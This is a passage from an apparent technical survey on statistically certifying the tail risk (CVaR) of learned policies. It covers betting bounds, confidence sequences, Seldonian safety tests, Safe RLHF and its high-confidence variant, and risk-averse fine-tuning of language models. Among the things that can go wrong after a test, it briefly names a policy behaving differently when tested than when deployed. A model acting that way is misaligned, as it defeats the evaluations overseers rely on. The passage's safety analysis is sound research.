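If the true mean is m or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

With 10,000 runs of cost 0 and the largest allowed stake, the wealth ends at 1/(1 − m)ⁿ, and the CVaR bound equals the floor of 0.006b. But this stake is risky, because a single run at the maximum cost would reduce the wealth to zero. Halving the stake doubles the bound to 0.012b but leaves some wealth after such a run. In the example with losses of 10 and 50, x = 10 and a stake of 0.35 (after rescaling the excess to lie between 0 and 1) give a CVaR bound of 28.9, compared with 30.6 from the empirical Bernstein bound and 27.8 from Student's t-test, which has only approximate coverage. A Seldonian algorithm could choose the stake from the candidate data.

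*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of betting, and the improvement comes from choosing better stakes. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) finds that its intervals adapt to both small variance and asymmetry and beat the alternatives in a test on a skewed beta distribution. This adaptation is useful for tail risk because the excess above x is zero in most runs and occasionally large.

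Snell and colleagues also computed a betting bound on the mean loss of the image system. It gave 0.055, compared with 0.088 for the Berk–Jones band and 0.142 for the uniform band. The actual mean was 0.048. Part of the advantage may come from how the method handles the 500 settings, which relies on the loss changing in only one direction as the setting changes. Betting also helps with data from another policy. In *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025) apply it to importance-weighted rewards from one-step decisions and get a better guarantee when the variance of those weighted rewards is small.

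For very small samples, *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) proposes an interval that is competitive with Student's t-test but requires only a known range. To find the upper bound, the method repeatedly draws n uniform random numbers, uses each sorted set as a possible CDF at the observed costs, and places the leftover probability at b. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of the resulting means. For 20 runs that all cost 0, it is 0.14b, which is the floor for a mean, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.27b. The interval's coverage is only conjectured, so a strict safety test can't rely on it. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) proves coverage for a related family of bounds. One of them is never looser than the classic bound that Anderson derived from a confidence band in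 1969. These methods take more computation than a formula, but they are attractive when runs are hard to collect.

### Checking results as data arrive

If a tester uses an ordinary confidence interval but checks after every batch and stops as soon as the policy passes, each check adds another chance to be wrong. For normally distributed data, a two-sided test with a 5% error rate gives at least one false alarm about 19% of the time if the tester checks after each of ten equal batches.

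A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the tester can check the results at any time and stop for any reason. Betting produces such a sequence because the limit on the wealth covers its whole history, not only its final value.

With the earlier limit of 0.5% on the probability of a bad run, a tester who bets the largest stake can check after every run and pass the policy at run 598 if none has gone badly, but a single bad run ends the test. With half the stake, a policy with no bad runs needs 1,194 runs to pass, but a bad run only halves the tester's wealth, and about 276 more good runs make up the loss. A confidence sequence is usually somewhat wider than an interval designed for one sample size, because the tester cannot tune the stakes to a known end point.

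Confidence sequences could also reduce the amount of safety data wasted after a result of No Solution Found. UMass lists the reuse of safety data as an open problem and names confidence sequences as one possible approach. With them, a tester can already collect more runs of the same candidate and continue the test. However, if the search uses the safety results to choose a new candidate, the original guarantee does not cover that candidate.

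### Bootstrap intervals and extreme value theory

Other methods obtain tighter bounds by giving up guaranteed coverage. For CVaR, the simplest bootstrap bound is the 95th percentile of the CVaRs computed from resampled sets of runs. This is justified in large samples because the resampled CVaRs vary around the sample CVaR roughly as the sample CVaR varies around the true one. The approximation requires tail costs with finite variance and enough runs in the tail, which contains only ten when α = 0.01 and there are 1,000 runs in total.

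The bootstrap cannot safely go below the floor. If a disaster occurs once in 5,000 runs on average, 13.5% of samples of 10,000 runs will contain none. If all other runs have zero loss, the bootstrap bound in those samples is 0, so a nominal 95% bound fails at least 13.5% of the time. Hanna, Thomas and colleagues call such methods "semi-safe" in *Data-efficient Policy Evaluation through Behavior Policy Search* and ask whether they are good enough.

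Extreme value theory goes further and predicts costs beyond the largest one observed. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the amount by which costs exceed a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

Pr(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. The user fits both to the observed excesses and can then calculate the CVaR for a tail with too little data to estimate it directly. For ξ below 1, the CVaR equals (VaR + β − ξu)/(1 − ξ).

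The CVaR estimate is sensitive to ξ. Suppose 5% of runs exceed u = 10 and β = 5. For the worst 0.1% of runs, the CVaR is about 53 if ξ = 0.2 and 70 if ξ = 0.3. With 500 runs above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.055, which is barely small enough to tell these two values apart.

The more serious problem is the assumption that the tail continues smoothly. This may be reasonable for flood heights or the size of insurance claims, but it is less convincing for a robot that brakes a little too late in hundreds of runs and hits a person in another, because the severity of a collision has little to do with the pattern of near misses. Like the sub-Gaussian assumption, it cannot be tested from any sample in the part of the tail that matters most. Extreme value theory is therefore better for deciding where to look for failures than for a test that must meet a fixed δ.

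### Capping costs and sampling hard situations

Capping costs at a lower maximum reduces the floor in proportion. If the true maximum is 1,000, the floor for 10,000 runs at α = 0.05 is 6, and with a cap of 100 it is 0.6. The user can recover some of the information the cap removes by adding a separate limit on how often costs exceed it. With δ divided equally between the two limits, the user can show from 10,000 zero-cost runs that the capped CVaR is at most 0.74 and that at most 0.037% of runs exceed the cap. For many applications, this pair is more useful than a very loose bound on the full CVaR.

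The floor also assumes that the runs occur under normal conditions. If a user knows that disasters happen only in heavy rain, and 1% of normal runs have heavy rain, then simulating 10,000 runs in heavy rain lowers the floor a hundredfold. This improvement comes entirely from knowing that the other conditions are safe. A user who doesn't know this has to test the other conditions too. If no run then ends in disaster, no split of the runs gives a tighter bound than the natural proportions, because moving runs from dry weather to rain leaves more room for undetected disasters in dry weather.

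Targeted sampling is more helpful when disasters do occur in the simulator and the aim is to measure how often. If a disaster has a probability of 0.001, its observed frequency in 10,000 runs has a standard error of 32% of the true value. Changing the simulation so that the disaster happens in 10% of runs, then giving each such run a weight of 0.01, reduces the error to 3%.

Hanna and colleagues automate the search for a good sampling policy. They use gradient descent to adjust the policy that collects the data, reducing the mean squared error of the importance-weighted estimate. The error itself is unknown, but its gradient can be estimated from the runs. The adjusted policy produces more of the runs that contribute heavily to the estimate. For tail risk, those are often disasters, so the method should be used in a simulator, where causing them harms nobody.

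### How many runs are enough?

The table gives the number of runs needed to get an upper bound within 0.1b of the sample CVaR, at δ = 0.05. In the first three columns of numbers, every run has cost 0. In the last three, half of the runs in the tail have cost b and all other runs have cost 0, so the sample CVaR is 0.5b and the bound must be at most 0.6b. The fixed-x methods use x = 0, and the betting figures assume the best stake for each case. The Berk–Jones figures are approximate.

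| Method | No losses, α = 0.1 | No losses, α = 0.05 | No losses, α = 0.01 | Half the tail at b, α = 0.1 | Half the tail at b, α = 0.05 | Half the tail at b, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | 1,600 | 3,300 | 17,000 |
| Fixed x, betting | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | 3,200 | 6,600 | 34,000 |
| Berk–Jones band | 700 | 1,400 | 7,000 | 5,500 | 11,500 | 60,000 |
| Fixed x, empirical Bernstein | 862 | 1,720 | 8,610 | 5,100 | 10,400 | 52,500 |
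| Mhammedi and colleagues | 1,270 | 2,550 | 12,700 | 9,900 | 19,800 | 98,800 |
| DKW band | 15,000 | 60,000 | 1,500,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Brown | 20,500 | 40,900 | 205,000 | 20,500 | 40,900 | 205,000 |

The exact binomial method does best here because every cost is either 0 or b. If some costs fell in between, it would treat every nonzero cost as b and could easily do worse than the methods below it. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the required runs by about ten for most methods, but by a hundred for the DKW band. Some of these samples are too large to collect in practice. If a run is one day of insulin treatment, 598 runs are about 20 months of data from one patient, and 60,000 runs are 164 years.

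## How does a learning algorithm use these bounds, and what has been tried?

A learning algorithm uses a bound first to search for a policy that is likely to pass the safety test, and then in the test itself. Researchers have applied this scheme to insulin dosing, language models and teamwork between robots, but almost always to limit an average. Most CVaR methods instead train a policy using an estimate of the tail risk and never test the result on separate data.

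### Predicting the result of the safety test

A search that only maximised performance would often propose policies that fail the test. The simple Seldonian algorithm from UMass therefore predicts the outcome from the candidate data:

predicted bound = m + 2 · t · s / √n

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates of g in the candidate data, n is the number of runs in the safety data, and t is the value from Student's t-distribution for the chosen δ. The test uses the same formula without the factor of 2, and takes m and s from the safety data.

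UMass' *Candidate Selection* turns the prediction into a score that an ordinary optimiser can maximise. If the predicted bound is zero or less, the score is the policy's estimated performance. Otherwise, the score is −100,000 minus the predicted bound, so a policy expected to fail always scores below one expected to pass. Subtracting the bound gives higher scores to failing policies that are closer to passing, which guides the optimiser towards them.

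UMass calls the factor of 2 "a hack" and explains that the search otherwise tends to be overconfident when performance and safety conflict. For example, suppose the average cost must be at most 10, costs have a standard deviation of 4, and the safety data contain 1,600 runs. At δ = 0.05 the test adds a margin of 0.165, so a policy passes if its average cost in the safety data is at most 9.835. A policy whose true average is 9.835 passes only half the time. Doubling the margin lowers the search's target to 9.67, and a policy with that true average passes 95% of the time.

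The search also tends to select policies that did well in the candidate data by luck. If it compares 100 policies that all have a true average of 10, using independent samples of 1,600 runs each, the lowest sample average will be about 9.75. The search would predict that this policy passes the safety test if it used a single margin, but not if it used a double margin. Doubling the margin is not always enough. With only 400 candidate runs per policy, the lowest sample average is about 9.5, and the search would propose that policy even with the double margin. The safety test would then reject it about 95% of the time.

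Dividing the data between the candidate and safety sets therefore involves a trade-off. More candidate data make the search less likely to choose a policy that looks good only by chance, while more safety data tighten the final bound. UMass' *Safety Test* puts 40% of the data into the candidate set and calls the choice arbitrary. UMass lists how best to divide the data as an open problem.

For a CVaR limit, the search can use the fixed-x route described earlier and predict the bound with whatever interval the test will use.

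### Why the test needs data that the search has not seen

Testing a policy on the search data would bring back the problem of multiple tests described earlier. Suppose now that each of the 100 policies has a true average just above 10, so the test should reject all of them. The chosen policy has about a 5% chance of passing on fresh data, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes on the search data is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the search will pick a policy that does.

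The same problem is why UMass asks for entirely new safety data after No Solution Found, but a developer who plans the retries in advance can reuse the same data. Suppose they allow at most ten attempts, test each at δ/10, and give the search no feedback except that the previous candidate failed. All ten candidates could then have been listed beforehand, because a pass would have ended the process. The ten error probabilities therefore add up to at most δ, and Hoeffding's margin grows by only a third. This no longer works if the search has access to the safety data or the computed bounds, because it can then fit its next candidate to chance features of the data.

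*SNPL* (2025), short for safe noisy policy learning, avoids splitting the data. It relies on algorithmic stability, meaning that changing one data point has little effect on which policy the algorithm is likely to choose. The chosen policy then reveals little about the particular sample, so the same data can be used for both learning and a guarantee. The method has a finite-sample version and an asymptotic one, and the paper tests both on personalised text-message delivery.

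### Dividing δ among several constraints

In the UMass formulation each constraint has its own δ, and the algorithm returns a policy only if every bound is zero or less. If the user instead wants all d constraints to hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, the usual method tests each at δ/d. With ten constraints, this again widens Hoeffding's margin by a third.

This division is unnecessary when the algorithm tests a single candidate and requires it to pass every test. A candidate that violates a constraint can be returned only if it passes the test for that constraint, which happens with probability at most δ. Requiring it to pass the other tests too can only lower the probability that it is returned. The user still has to divide δ when a single constraint combines several intervals, as in the earlier comparison of two patient groups, or when all the reported bounds must hold at once.

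### What a loose bound does to the result

A loose bound can make the algorithm return no policy, or choose one far more cautious than the user asked for. For 10,000 flawless runs at α = δ = 0.05, the earlier DKW bound was 0.245b, so if the CVaR limit is below 0.245b, the algorithm will always return No Solution Found.

Now suppose the limit is 0.3b and every run has a cost of either 0 or b, with b representing a disaster. The limit allows disasters in 1.5% of runs, or 150 out of 10,000. A test based on the DKW bound passes a policy only if it has at most 27 disasters in those 10,000 runs, whereas a test using the fixed-x route with the empirical Bernstein bound allows 112. A search that accounts for the DKW test must therefore look for policies that cause less than a fifth of the permitted disasters. In insulin treatment, the weakness of the DKW bound might lead the search to a policy that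 satisfies the limit but gives too little insulin, leaving patients with high blood sugar.

*Conformal Policy Control* describes a less demanding guarantee, which bounds the expected value of a loss. These bounds are tighter on average but allow occasional violations.

### Systems that certify an average

UMass' *Example* applies the scheme to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The insulin formula has two adjustable numbers. One sets the dose for a given amount of carbohydrate, and the other sets the correction for high blood sugar. A physician proposes a range for each number, and the two ranges form a square. The algorithm looks for a smaller square inside this one to draw the two numbers from each day.

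The constraint is that the average penalty for low blood sugar must be no higher than under the physician's square, where it was about 5.4 over 5,000 simulated days. In the code, this penalty grows with the fifth power of the distance below the target, so a reading 60 units below is penalized 32 times as much as one 30 units below. Limiting the average penalty therefore already gives severe episodes extra weight, which is part of the purpose of a CVaR limit.

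The safety test used half of the data, with δ = 0.05. In 100 trials at each of ten data sizes, the algorithm began to return solutions at about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to return one every time. It never returned a policy that violated the constraint, whereas a version without the constraint or the test returned such policies with up to 100 days of data. The search also overfitted in the way described above. When it could choose the size of the new region freely, it shrank the region until only a few recorded days fell inside. Penalising small regions did not fully solve this, so the developers fixed the area at a third of the original. The patient was one of the simulator's less volatile ones. The guarantee is also only approximate if the interval comes from Student's t-test, as it does in UMass's introductory guide to the same toolkit.

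A different design avoids refusals by staying close to a policy already in use. Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, consider a task with several rewards and require the new policy to be about as good as the old one on each of them. Their method estimates a model of the environment from old data and bounds its error for every situation and action. The new policy may then depart from the old one only where the model is reliable:

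Σ (error bound for the action) × |new probability − old probability| ≤ ε, in every situation

The new policy must also perform at least as well as the old one on each reward, as estimated with the model. The old policy meets both conditions, so a solution always exists. The experiments used a grid world and the task of choosing fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis.

The guarantee applies to the mean return and can be very weak. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return falls short of the old one's by at most εv/(1 − γ), where v is the largest possible value and γ is the discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the permitted shortfall is 40. This is the full width of the range of possible values, −20 to 20, so the bound is vacuous. It is informative only when ε is below 2(1 −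 γ), which is 0.1 in this example. Satija and colleagues also describe a version that uses importance weights and tests each reward at δ/d.

Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, choose among ready-made policies for an agent working with unfamiliar teammates. They model the teammates and the environment to reduce the noise in the importance weights, then apply either an empirical Bernstein bound or Student's t-test. The behavioural constraints again limit expected values, such as the expected number of collisions.

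Two recent methods that aim to stay safe throughout training also limit expected cost. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) starts from a policy known to be safe and gradually mixes in a new one, so that every mixture satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with probability at least 1 − 2δ that every policy used in training meets its limit, but stresses that individual runs may exceed it.

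### Safe RLHF and its high-confidence version

Developers usually fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's preferences between responses and then trains the language model to score well on it. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a second model that scores harmfulness, and maximises the average reward while limiting the average harm score.

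*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a limit on the harm of every possible response is hard to enforce with neural networks, so Safe RLHF and many other methods limit the average harm instead. Many harmless responses can then offset a few very harmful ones.

Safe RLHF enforces the limit by subtracting a weight λ times the harm score from the reward (*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 2025). The algorithm raises λ when the average harm is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. This is the Lagrangian method, and it does not account for sampling error.

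*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* calls its method HC-RLHF and adds that allowance in two places. During training, the average harm score plus K standard deviations must be below the threshold τ, where

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

B is the number of samples in a training batch, and n is the number in the safety data. The first term allows for the small batches used in training, and the second is the doubled margin of the simple Seldonian algorithm. After training, the algorithm returns the model only if it passes a t-test on held-out prompts. The guarantee is approximate because it relies on the t-test, which Hoeffding's inequality could replace if scores are bounded.

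The first term can make training very cautious. With batches of 64, n = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.69, so the search targets an average 0.69 standard deviations below the threshold, while the test requires only 0.02. The formula penalises the standard deviation but does not limit the variance, since K shrinks as the batches and the safety set grow.

The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. For the Llama model, GPT-4 compared HC-RLHF's and Safe RLHF's responses to 100 unseen prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

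A smaller experiment tested the guarantee in 30 trials with the smallest model, 1,000 training samples and δ = 0.1. The algorithm never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just inside the permitted 10%. But the trials resampled the same data, so they are weaker evidence than 30 new data sets would be. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the test rejects unsafe ones.

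Another experiment varied the threshold, using 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. Both methods produced safe models at thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did at −9 and −12. Each threshold had only one trial, so the results illustrate the benefit of a margin but don't measure how often either method fails.

### Training against CVaR

CVaR-constrained reinforcement learning began with a similar use of λ. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and Janson (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, minimise expected cost subject to a limit either on CVaR or on the probability of a high cost. For CVaR, the combined objective is

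E[X] + λ ( x + E[(X − x)⁺]/α − limit )

The algorithm samples runs, estimates the gradient, adjusts the policy and x to reduce the objective, and adjusts λ to increase it. When costs in the tail are too high, λ grows and the next updates put more weight on avoiding them. Convergence results for such algorithms describe what training approaches after very many updates, but give no confidence bound for the policy obtained after a finite number.

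Worst-case soft actor-critic, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines this idea with the soft actor-critic algorithm described earlier. It learns the mean and variance of future costs and calculates the CVaR as if those costs were normally distributed. At α = 0.05, this gives the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. The approximation can be badly wrong even when the mean and variance are exact. If a policy's cost is 100 in 5% of runs and zero otherwise, the formula gives about 50, while the true CVaR is 100.

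*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) places a CVaR limit on the speed of simulated robots and solves the resulting problem with a standard training algorithm. Its experiments compare the learned threshold with the CVaR observed after training. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) updates λ using the sample CVaR instead of the sample mean. The sample CVaR is never lower than the sample mean, so the penalty rises faster when costs are too high and relaxes more slowly when they fall. The paper also bounds the probability of exceeding the safety threshold, but this result assumes that the true CVaR is already within its limit, which a safety test would have to establish.

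Small batches give noisy estimates of tail risk. Suppose a disaster has a loss of 100 and happens in 1% of runs, so the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. About 53% of batches of 64 runs contain no disaster, and their sample CVaR is 0. If the algorithm averages the worst four runs in each batch, its mean estimate across all batches is about 16.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses this problem by limiting the mean and variance instead. By Cantelli's inequality, the VaR is at most the mean plus √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations, which is also the upper bound on CVaR given earlier. The method keeps this quantity below the limit. According to the paper, direct tail estimates collapse when violations are rare, while the estimate of this quantity remains stable. It works less well as a certificate, since for 10,000 flawless runs, combining guaranteed bounds on the mean and standard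 deviation gives a CVaR bound of about 0.12b, compared with 0.017b from the fixed-x route.

*DiffCVaR* (2026) adjusts each robot action as little as possible to satisfy a CVaR condition on the robot's safety margin. If each of K steps has a risk of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/K), the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. For 100 steps and ε = 0.05, the risk per step can be at most about 0.0005. This guarantee covers a finite run and depends on stated assumptions about the system, not on testing the policy on a finite sample.

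### Tail risk in language models

Risk-averse RLHF (Chaudhary et al., 2024) applies CVaR to language models by sampling responses, ranking them by reward and updating the model using the worst ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) extends this method to a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution after training.

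Both methods calculate the CVaR of the responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. This average can differ greatly from the CVaR over all responses. If a model always gives a response of cost b to 1% of prompts and a response of zero cost to the rest, the average of the per-prompt CVaRs is only 0.01b, but the overall CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.2b. The objective therefore protects more against rare harmful responses to ordinary prompts than against prompts that reliably cause harm.

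In the experiments, such training lowered the measured tail cost. The worst 20% of the original model's text continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.460. Risk-averse RLHF reduced this to 0.292 when trained at α = 0.9 and to 0.105 when trained at α = 0.1. The single adjustable model also reached 0.105, although it was not trained at α = 0.2. Performance fell on another task, writing positive film reviews, where training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 lowered the average score over the worst 80% of outputs from 0.89 to 0.79. Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges and that its performance carries over to values of α between those used in training, but neither result uses held-out data to bound the tail cost of a finished model.

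*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), which compares the whole distribution of a policy's harm scores with a reference model's. RAD sorts both sets of scores, subtracts the policy's score from the reference score at each rank, and requires the average of the positive differences to be at least a chosen amount. Weighting the worst ranks more heavily turns this into a constraint on the tail, and CVaR is one such weighting.

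The constraint is weaker than its name suggests, because it ignores ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose lower scores are better and the reference model always scores 0, while the new one scores −20 in 90% of responses and 100 in the rest. With equal weights, the improvements average 18 over all ranks, which satisfies a requirement of 10 even though the tail is far worse. The reduction in risk claimed in the paper therefore holds only if the new model is no longer worse at any rank, which, according to the paper, typically happens as training converges.

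With the CVaR weighting, 97% of responses were safe according to the harm model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The tail scores improved, but the average harm score was worse and the responses won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. A version weighted towards VaR produced only 88% safe responses. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the CVaR version in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Chittepu and colleagues trained the policy under the constraint using the Lagrangian method and estimated quantiles, but did not run a high-confidence test afterwards.

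*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against harm while the model generates text. *Safety Instincts* (2025) trains the model by rewarding low entropy, on the grounds that aligned models tend to be more confident when they refuse harmful requests than when they give harmful answers. It does not set or test a limit on entropy.

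### Methods that combine CVaR with a guarantee

The table shows how the main systems divide. "Approximate" means that the guarantee relies on Student's t-test.

| System | Quantity controlled | Confidence guarantee from finite data |
|---|---|---|
| Seldonian diabetes example | Mean cost of low blood sugar | Approximate with a t-test |
| Multi-objective safe policy improvement | Mean return for each reward | Yes, but often weak |
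| Seldonian ad hoc teamwork | Mean of each behaviour measure | Yes, or approximate |
| Safe RLHF | Mean harm score | No |
| HC-RLHF | Mean harm score | Approximate |
| CVaR-constrained policy gradient | CVaR or probability of a high cost | No |
| Worst-case soft actor-critic | CVaR under a normal approximation | No |
| Risk-averse and risk-conditioned RLHF | CVaR for each prompt, averaged | No |
| RAD | Weighted differences in harm scores | No |
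| Prompt risk control | CVaR and other risk measures | Yes |

Prompt risk control is the clearest exception to the pattern. Zollo and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as a way to choose the instructions given to a language model. The user scores the model's responses to a sample of inputs under each candidate prompt. The user then calculates an upper bound on a risk measure for each prompt, using the confidence bands of quantile risk control, and keeps only the prompts whose bound is acceptable. The method does not change the language model, so it can only select from a short list of prompts, not search the much larger space of policies that training explores.

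Pariente and Indelman's planning method, described earlier, also combines CVaR with finite-sample bounds, but it does not certify a learned policy on runs of the real system.

None of these systems trains a policy against CVaR and then certifies its CVaR on held-out runs, although the mathematics allows it. HC-RLHF's safety set of 4,000 prompts would be large enough to give a useful bound. Suppose harm scores are capped to lie between 0 and b, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. If every response scored 0, the fixed-x route with x = 0 would give a CVaR bound of 0.035b. If 3% of responses had the maximum score and the rest scored 0, the sample CVaR would be 0.6b and the bound about 0.77b.

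### Is training without a certificate enough?

The case for uncertified training is mainly practical. It works with large neural networks, and it uses all the data to improve the policy instead of holding some out in a safety set. A test based on a guaranteed bound may reject policies that are much better than the current one, especially when α is small. The toxicity results show a large reduction in tail cost without such a test, and a developer choosing between two training methods may reasonably prefer the one with the lower measured tail cost.

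But a lower measured tail risk does not show that the true tail risk is below a given limit. The smallest tail fraction used for training in those experiments was 0.1, where bad outcomes are common enough to estimate. Training also favours policies whose tail risk looks low in the training samples. If the limit matters, the policy needs a final check on data not used in training.

The argument about scale applies less to this final check than to training. A safety test only needs the cost of each run, so it takes no more data for a large network than for a small one. HC-RLHF tested 3-billion-parameter models with the same kind of interval that UMass uses for simple regression. For language models and simulators, a few thousand extra runs usually take little compute compared with training. In insulin treatment, each run takes a day, so a developer may have to accept a weaker limit or keep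 the existing treatment.

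## What can go wrong after a policy has passed?

A policy that has passed a safety test may still break its limit. By chance, the safety data may have made the policy look safer than it is, and δ limits the probability of that error. But δ doesn't account for false assumptions behind the bound. For example, conditions may change after the test, runs may depend on one another, the cost may leave out some of the harm, or the policy may behave differently when tested than when deployed.

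### What 1 − δ promises

δ is a failure rate over repeated draws of the data, not the probability that a particular policy is bad. The same holds for a confidence band. In a proof by Chandak and colleagues, the true CDF is fixed, and the band is random because it is computed from random data.

The probability that a policy that passes is bad also depends on the proportion of candidates that are bad. Suppose a test passes 5% of bad candidates and 80% of good ones. If half of all candidates are bad, about 6% of the policies that pass are bad. If 95% of candidates are bad, about 54% of the policies that pass are bad, even though δ is 0.05 in both cases.

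Errors also add up across tests. A company that certifies 100 policies at δ = 0.05 has to allow for up to five bad ones on average. Reducing δ to 0.001 lowers this limit to 0.1 and widens Hoeffding's margin by only about 50%.

A policy that passes the test can still incur the maximum cost on individual runs. If costs lie between 0 and b, a CVaR limit of 0.1b at α = 0.05 allows a cost of b in up to 0.5% of runs, or 5,000 in a million.

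### When conditions change

If the CDF of costs shifts by up to ε after the test, the effect is the same as an error of ε in an estimated CDF. At α = 0.05, a shift of 0.01 can raise the mean by a hundredth of the range of costs and the CVaR by a fifth of that range. The CVaR is more sensitive by a factor of 1/α because it averages only the tail, and 1% of all runs is a fifth of the worst 5%.

For 10,000 flawless runs, the fixed-x route with the empirical Bernstein bound gave a CVaR bound of 0.017b. A shift of 0.01 raises this to 0.217b, and more runs under the old conditions cannot remove the added 0.2b. The bound would stay below a limit of 0.1b only if the shift were less than about 0.004.

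Variance and policy entropy are less sensitive. The variance can rise by at most ε times the squared range, a tighter limit than the general one given earlier. If 1% of situations change, the average policy entropy moves by at most 1% of its range. With the earlier cap of 1 nat, a lower bound of 0.058 would fall to no less than 0.048. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that such limits on CVaR and variance require bounded costs.

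Chandak and colleagues handle a sudden shift by widening UnO's confidence band, lowering its lower curve by ε and raising its upper curve by ε while keeping both between 0 and 1. If the shift is no larger than ε, the wider band contains the new CDF with probability at least 1 − δ. A user of the fixed-x route can instead add ε(b − x)/α to the CVaR bound.

ε is hard to choose because the old data contain no information about the new conditions. Using the DKW inequality to show that ε is at most 0.01 would take more than 18,000 runs under the new conditions, even if the old CDF were known exactly and the new sample matched it. Anyone who has those runs can test the policy on them directly.

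A user who knows what kind of change to expect can often use a smaller margin. For example, heavy rain may become more common without creating any new kind of accident. If no outcome becomes more than twice as probable, the new CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most the old CVaR at α = 0.025. This follows from the earlier description of CVaR as the highest average over a set of reweighted distributions. The user halves α in the test, and the bound for the flawless record rises from 0.017b to 0.034b instead of 0.217b. This adjustment does not protect against outcomes that were impossible before.

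### Gradual drift

To handle gradual change, Chandak and colleagues forecast the CDF. At each of UnO's key points, every past run gives a noisy estimate of the CDF at that time. They fit a smooth curve to these estimates and extend it into the future. They get an interval from the wild bootstrap, which repeatedly perturbs each run's deviation from the curve at random and refits the curve, then measures how much the forecasts vary. The interval's coverage is approximate, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of past runs.

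One test of this used a simulated recommender system with five items whose appeal to users could drift over 1,000 episodes. A random policy collected the data, and the goal was to bound the CDF of a policy that was nearly optimal for episode 1,001. Without drift, the ordinary band and the forecast band both roughly contained the true CDF, and the ordinary band was tighter. With drift, the ordinary band failed to contain the true CDF, and it could be badly wrong when the drift was fast. The forecast band widened as the drift got faster but remained more accurate.

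This test favoured forecasting because the forecasts were for only one episode ahead. An abrupt change would break the assumption of a smooth trend. Forecasts of the tail are likely to be the least reliable, since 1,000 episodes contain only about 50 from the worst 5%.

### Guarantees for new environments

Another approach treats the environment as random. Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists generalisation guarantees over distributions of tasks among the framework's extensions. In the version by Kostas and others (2021), the algorithm trains on a sample of environments, and the guarantee covers new environments drawn from the same distribution. The sample size for this guarantee is the number of environments, so 500 runs in each of 20 hospitals count as 20 observations.

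*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) also lets the distribution of environments change. It trains a policy to avoid obstacles that tend to be small, then tests it on obstacles of more varied sizes. With 5,000 training environments, it guarantees an average success rate of 80.3% for every distribution within a chosen Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the training distribution. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and a value of 0.0002 or less ensures that no event's probability changes by more than 0.01. A change of that size has little effect on a mean such as a success rate, but it could again add a fifth of the range to CVaR at α = 0.05.

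If the new environment is available, a modest number of runs there may be more useful than a guarantee that covers many hypothetical environments. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) bounds the whole CDF of a robot's performance in new environments, for policies that learned by imitating demonstrations. The bounds held about 95% of the time, whereas plain estimates from the same runs were too optimistic about half the time. The change of environment harmed performance in two of the tasks but not in the others. The drawback is that the robot has to fail in the new environment before the test can detect a problem.

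### Runs that fail together

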